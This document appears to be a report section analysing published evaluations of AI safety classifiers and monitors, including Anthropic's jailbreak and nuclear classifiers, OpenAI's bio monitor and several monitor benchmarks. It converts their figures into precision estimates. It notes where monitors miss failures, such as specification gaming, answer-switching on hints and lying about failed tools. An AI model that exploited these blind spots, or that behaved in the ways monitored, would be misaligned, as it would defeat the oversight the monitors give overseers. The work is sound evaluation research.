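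Anthropic has published the most about its filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that block jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). OpenAI runs monitors for biological and chemical threats, and the technology site Nerdschalk reported a test result for one of them.

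Three benchmarks test monitors of models and agents. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as monitors for several kinds of misbehaviour. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on failures unlike those in their training data. *PreAct-Bench* tests whether monitors can predict unethical acts from an agent's early steps.

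| Evaluation | What counts as positive | Positives | Negatives | Reported result | Can a reader work out precision in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | A jailbreak attempt | Attempts held back from training | 5,000 real conversations, unlabelled | Jailbreak success cut from 86% to 4.4%; refusals up 0.38 points | Roughly, for an assumed prevalence |
| Cunningham and colleagues | An exchange with harmful weapons content | About 7,000 red-team exchanges; 198,000 further attempts on the final system | A month of real traffic, unlabelled | 0.05% of traffic flagged; one serious vulnerability | Roughly, for an assumed prevalence and recall |
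| Nuclear classifier, Anthropic | A concerning conversation about nuclear weapons | About 220 synthetic prompts | About 80 synthetic prompts | 94.8% recall, no false positives | Only within a very wide range |
| OpenAI's biological monitor, Nerdschalk | A prompt about biological or chemical threats | Test prompts | None given with the result | 98.7% blocked | No |
| Yang and colleagues | A response that misbehaves | 1,505, many of them elicited with misleading cues | 1,505 benign responses to the same tasks | Miss rate and false-alarm rate | Yes, for negatives like these |
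| Feng and colleagues | Seven unfamiliar kinds of failure | 10,235 conversations | 2,160 familiar, safe conversations | Recall at fixed false-positive rates | Yes, for negatives like these |
| *PreAct-Bench* | The early steps of an unethical plan | About 1,000 plans written by GPT-5-mini | About 1,000 ethical plans for the same tasks | Miss rate, and precision at 8% prevalence | Yes |

The counts for the nuclear classifier are estimates, explained below.

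### Flag rates on real traffic

Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, meaning its verdicts did not affect what users saw. The system flagged 0.05% of queries.

When harmful queries are very rare, this share, q, is a close upper estimate of the false-positive rate, because almost all the flags are false alarms. For an assumed prevalence π and recall r, the false-positive rate is (q − πr) / (1 − π) and the precision is πr / q. The table assumes a recall of 90%.

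| Harmful share of queries | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.005% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.041% | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.049% | 1.8% |
| 1 in a million | 0.050% | 0.2% |

The flag rate overstates the false-positive rate by a factor of only about 1.02 if one query in 100,000 is harmful, but by a factor of 10 if one in 2,000 is. The flag rate alone doesn't determine precision, which ranges from 0.2% to 90% in the table.

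Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper gives it as a share of all queries. The summary's wording implies that every flag was a mistake, so if anything it makes the filter look worse than it is.

The same summary describes the result as an 87% drop from the original system's refusal rate of 0.38%. That comparison is less solid, because the 0.38% was an increase of about 19 refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, which Anthropic described at the time as not statistically significant. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, it refused 0.073% of real traffic, and the drop from that rate is about 32%. Two intermediate designs refused even less than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The final system's clearest advantage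 is that it needs about one-eighth as much computation as the less demanding of those two.

The false-positive rates of the older design and the first intermediate design also varied with the traffic. The researchers had set both to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, but on Anthropic's own traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%.

An average over all traffic can also hide a high rate of flags for a few users. The final system's first stage is a linear probe, which flagged more benign scientific requests than the separate classifiers did when each flagged 0.1% of WildChat. Suppose that 1% of queries concern chemistry or biology and that all the final system's flags fall on them. Then 5% of those queries would be flagged, a hundred times the published rate, and a chemistry teacher would be flagged far more often than someone who uses Claude to plan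 holidays.

The probe passes 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with a larger classifier's. The system flags 0.05% of traffic, so the second stage confirms fewer than one in a hundred of the probe's alarms. If harmful queries are rare, nearly all of those alarms must be false, so this rate measures how the second stage performs on the hard negatives it must handle. Few published tests of two-stage detectors include such a measurement.

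### Why recall has to come from elsewhere

Harmful queries are hard to collect from real traffic because they are so rare. If one query in 100,000 is harmful, a tester would have to read about ten million queries to find 100 harmful ones. Reading only the flagged queries would be much quicker, but it would leave out the harmful queries the filter missed, which are needed to calculate recall. Developers therefore write harmful queries themselves or pay people to attack the system.

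Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to obtain harmful information. They kept only exchanges from people whose attempts had never been used in training, which guards against a classifier recognising a person's style. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, the best probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed.

If 1.4% of attacks succeed, the classifier's recall may still be lower than 98.6%, because some attacks fail only because the model refuses or gives a useless answer. The first system's results allow a better estimate because they include a test without classifiers. In that test, 86% of the jailbreak attempts succeeded, compared with 4.4% when the classifiers were used, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attempts that would otherwise have worked. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a recall of 95%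 and the 0.38% increase in refusals would give a precision of about 2.5%.

The main measure of robustness for the final system is different again. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability, an attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Cunningham and colleagues report this as 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand queries. This figure reflects how much work it takes to find a successful attack. It is not a miss rate, because the numerator counts attack strategies and the denominator counts individual queries, many of them failed drafts of the same idea.

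The final system's result also rests on a single vulnerability found in 198,000 queries. An earlier two-stage version had five such vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries. At that rate, if attempts were independent, 198,000 queries would reveal one or none about half the time. The final system may therefore be no more robust than the earlier version, although it uses far less compute.

Even a well-measured recall on red-team cases applies only to red-teamers, who work for a reward, from a list of questions, and with a good idea of what the filter is meant to catch. Someone with a real plan might be more skilled or much clumsier, and nobody has enough confirmed cases to say which is typical.

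### Classifiers for nuclear and biological content

The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators for distinguishing worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on synthetic prompts, because the agency couldn't share classified material and the company couldn't share users' conversations. Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of the worrying prompts, with no false positives and an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

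Anthropic says only that the test used "hundreds" of prompts, but the three percentages are enough to calculate the share that were positives. There were no false positives, so every error was a miss, and the overall error rate (3.8%) equals the share of positives multiplied by the miss rate (5.2%). Positives therefore made up about 73% of the test. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the test used more than 300 prompts. With 300 prompts, about 219 would have been positives and 81 negatives.

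By the same reasoning as the rule of three, no false alarms in 81 cases is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 3.6%. That limit applies to harmless conversations about nuclear subjects. The rate on all traffic would be far lower, because a classifier like this is unlikely to flag conversations about unrelated subjects. The prevalence to use when calculating precision is therefore the share of nuclear conversations that are worrying. If that share were one in 100, precision could be anywhere from 21% to 100%, and if it were one in 1,000, anywhere from 2.5% to 100%.

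Anthropic was more confident, and took the result to suggest that the classifier wouldn't flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. In real traffic, the classifier soon raised a different kind of false alarm. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second Anthropic tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as discussions of current affairs.

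Anthropic concludes that synthetic data struggle to capture grey areas. The false-positive rate can also change from week to week with the news, even when the classifier stays the same. A test run in a quiet month would have missed the false positives linked to the news, however many real conversations it included.

The labels may be uncertain too. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that a provider can struggle to tell a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone trying to build a bomb. Synthetic prompts avoid this problem because the person who writes each prompt also decides its label.

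During the deployment, some of Anthropic's own red-teamers sent deliberately worrying prompts without knowing that the classifier was running, and it caught them. This comes close to a proper test of recall, because planting known positives in real traffic is a good way to measure recall under working conditions. To make it an actual measurement, Anthropic would need to publish how many such prompts the red-teamers sent and how many the classifier flagged.

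Nerdschalk reports that OpenAI's biological monitor for o3 and o4-mini blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in tests, and that red-teamers spent about 1,000 hours flagging unsafe conversations to help train it. The monitor's precision can't be estimated from the 98.7% without a false-positive rate or a flag rate from real use.

OpenAI later introduced ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as highly capable in biology and chemistry, which activated further safeguards. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's systems recognise high-risk topics with a filter that uses little compute, then run a more compute-intensive classifier only on what the filter selects.

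The two stages of such a system detect different things. A topic filter should select a student's question about how viruses replicate, but the system as a whole should not raise an alarm over it. High precision at the first stage would mean only that most of the selected conversations were about biology. A reader who wants to calculate the precision of the final alarms needs the second stage's error rates on the conversations the first stage selected, because these include nearly all the hard negatives.

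### Monitors that miss less and flag more

Yang and colleagues paired each of their 1,505 cases of misbehaviour with a benign response to the same task. The cases fall into three groups. In the first, a model gives harmful help or writes insecure code. In the second, it abandons a correct answer because of a hint in the prompt, such as a user saying they are certain the answer is D. In the third, called specification gaming, it satisfies the letter of a task while defeating its purpose.

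Across the 22 models, those that missed fewer cases tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54. Yang and colleagues call this an inherent tension between safety and usefulness. Any single monitor does face this tradeoff as its threshold changes, but the correlation across monitors is only moderate, so some can still be better than others on both measures.

They also compared two prompts. The direct prompt asked only for a yes-or-no verdict. The other told the monitor that it "must identify any misbehavior" and asked it to quote its evidence. The table gives the results for four models, with d′ (a measure of how well a monitor separates the classes) and precision calculated from the published rates.

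| Monitor | Prompt | Recall | False-positive rate | d′ | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Direct | 64% | 32% | 0.83 | 2.0% |
| | Evidence | 75% | 50% | 0.67 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Direct | 83% | 41% | 1.18 | 2.0% |
| | Evidence | 87% | 53% | 1.05 | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Direct | 85% | 36% | 1.39 | 2.3% |
| | Evidence | 93% | 58% | 1.27 | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Direct | 70% | 39% | 0.80 | 1.8% |
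| | Evidence | 80% | 36% | 1.20 | 2.2% |

For the first three models, asking for evidence worked much like a leading question. They caught more misbehaviour, flagged even more benign responses and were slightly worse at telling the two apart, although the prompt also told them to be conservative and to report nothing if the evidence was insufficient. Qwen3-14B was an exception, improving on both counts. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that prompts mainly shift the trade-off therefore holds for most of these models.

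If 1% of responses were bad, an alarm from any of these monitors would only about double the chance that the flagged response was bad. As a forecast, that is probably too pessimistic. The models are older, and the benchmark concentrates on ones that cost less than $10 per million output tokens because monitoring everything is expensive. The benign responses are also unusually hard to classify. In the specification-gaming group, they come from models that were tempted to cheat but did not, and DeepSeek-V3 flagged 65% of them under the direct prompt.

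Some of the flags counted as false alarms may be correct. For harmful questions, the benchmark takes its labels from HH-RLHF, a collection in which people compared two answers to the same request, and it labels the preferred answer benign. But the better of two answers to a harmful request can still be harmful.

Yang and colleagues then trained small models as monitors, to see whether training on easily detected misbehaviour would help them detect subtler kinds. After training on insecure code, Qwen3-8B caught 99.7% of insecure code and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the secure versions. If 1% of the code it checked were insecure, 26% of its flags would be correct. It missed 90% of specification gaming in code, which it hadn't been trained on, up from 43% before the training.

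They treat the second result as a failure to generalise. But the false-positive rate on those tasks also fell, from 47% to about 1%, a rough figure based on at most four false alarms. At 1% prevalence, precision would rise from about 1% to 9%. The training made the monitor far more reluctant to flag anything of this kind, but there is no sign that it became worse at telling good from bad. A lower threshold might recover much of the lost recall.

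### A guard model on unfamiliar failures

Testing a guard model on new kinds of unsafe conversation is difficult because commercial guard models have already been trained on most kinds anyone can think of. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own model on a narrow set of 85,164 conversations, then testing it on seven kinds of failure they had left out of that set.

They set the threshold so that the guard model flagged a chosen share of 2,160 familiar, safe conversations. The version built on Gemma 2 9B had an average recall of 33.7% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, 38.8% at 1% and 44.1% at 2%. The table converts these rates into counts and precision for 100,000 conversations. A prevalence of 1% is roughly what OpenAI's figures suggest for deception by gpt-5-thinking, and 0.1% would suit rarer failures.

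| False-positive rate | Hits at 1% prevalence | False alarms | Precision | Hits at 0.1% prevalence | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 337 | 495 | 41% | 34 | 500 | 6.3% |
| 1% | 388 | 990 | 28% | 39 | 999 | 3.7% |
| 2% | 441 | 1,980 | 18% | 44 | 1,998 | 2.2% |

In these rows, loosening the threshold from 0.5% to 2% at the lower prevalence catches about 10 more failures and adds about 1,500 false alarms, or 144 for each extra failure caught. At the higher prevalence, it adds 14 false alarms for each extra failure caught. Someone who considers a miss as bad as 50 false alarms should choose the looser threshold at the higher prevalence and the stricter one at the lower.

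These figures are uncertain because the 0.5% false-positive rate is based on only about 11 false alarms in 2,160 conversations. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.25% to 0.9%, so precision could be anywhere from about 4% to 12% when prevalence is 0.1%.

The average recall of 38.8% also somewhat overstates how well unfamiliar failures were detected. It is the mean of eight results, including the guard model's 90.8% on familiar unsafe conversations. Without that result, the average over the seven unfamiliar failures is 31.3%. Recall varied widely among those seven. The guard model caught 82.7% of responses that tried to control the user, but 0.6% of those that lied about a missing or failed tool and none of the insecure code. These averages weight every failure equally, so they predict recall in use only if all the failures are equally common.

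Feng and colleagues added detectors that flag anything unlike the training data, to catch more of the unfamiliar failures. The best combination raised the average detection rate across the seven unfamiliar failures from 31.3% to 39.2%, while the false-positive rate on familiar conversations stayed at 1%. But when they translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, a version of the guard model with one of the added detectors flagged 98.4% of them, while the guard model alone flagged none.

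If one safe conversation in 100 were unfamiliar in this way, that version's overall false-positive rate would almost double, from 1% to about 2%, and its precision would roughly halve. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut its false-positive rate on Swahili to 7.6%. This fix is easy once a developer knows which kinds of safe conversation are unfamiliar to the detector, but until then the published false-positive rate doesn't cover them.

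General models prompted to score conversations from 0 to 100 did badly for a different reason. They occasionally rated safe conversations as very unsafe, so keeping false alarms at 1% required an extreme threshold. At that threshold, recall was zero for five of the six models tested. A monitor that looks reasonable when it flags 10% of traffic may have no usable setting at 1%.

### *PreAct-Bench* below 8%

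*PreAct-Bench* is unusual among these benchmarks because it reports precision at a chosen prevalence, 8%, alongside the miss rate. It calls a monitor informative if it misses no more than 25% of unethical plans and at least 70% of its alarms are correct. None of the seven monitors in its main comparison meets both conditions over all five subject areas. GPT-5.4 meets both on academic plans, where it misses 22% of the unethical ones.

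Since unethical plans may be much rarer than 8%, the table also gives the precision at lower prevalences.

| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 8% | Precision at 1% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 86% | 14% | 35% | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 73% | 0.8% | 89% | 49% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 0% | at least 95% | at least 70% | at least 19% |

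*PreAct-Bench* reports a precision of 1.000 for GPT-5.4. The model raised no false alarms on about 1,000 ethical plans, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%, so the table gives lower limits. Qwen3-30B comfortably passes the benchmark's 70% test at 8% prevalence but would fail it at 1%.

GPT-5.4's result is the strongest for any agent monitor in this section, but it comes from synthetic plans, and detectors of hijacked agents did no better than chance when moved from one benchmark to another.

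### What a reader needs to work out precision

Several of these evaluations took a great deal of work and still leave out a number that would have cost nothing to print.

| What the developer publishes | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|
| Recall and false-positive rate at the same threshold, with the number of cases | Precision at any prevalence, with a margin of error |
| Recall and precision at a stated prevalence | The same, but a precision of 100% also requires the number of negatives |
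| Recall on test cases and the flag rate on real traffic | Precision for an assumed prevalence, if real positives resemble the test cases |
| The flag rate alone | The number of alarms, and an upper limit on the false-positive rate |
| Recall or a block rate alone | Nothing about precision |
| F1 on a balanced test | A range for recall, and almost nothing about precision |
| Vulnerabilities found per thousand attempts | Neither recall nor precision |

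*PreAct-Bench* reports that Qwen3-30B's F1 on academic plans fell from 0.880 to 0.206 when the monitor saw only the first 40% of the steps. On a balanced test, an F1 of 0.206 is compatible with any false-positive rate from zero to 100%, with recall rising from 11% to 23% across that range. The monitor's precision at 1% prevalence could therefore be anywhere from 0.2% to 100%.

All the calculations for real traffic in this section depend on a guess about prevalence. A developer with a working filter can avoid the guess by taking a random sample of flagged conversations and checking how many are harmful. A sample of 300 would give an estimate of precision accurate to within about six percentage points. Anthropic has already examined flagged nuclear conversations and found that some were only about the news. If it published how many of a random sample of those flags were real attempts at misuse,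 readers would have a direct estimate of the classifier's precision.
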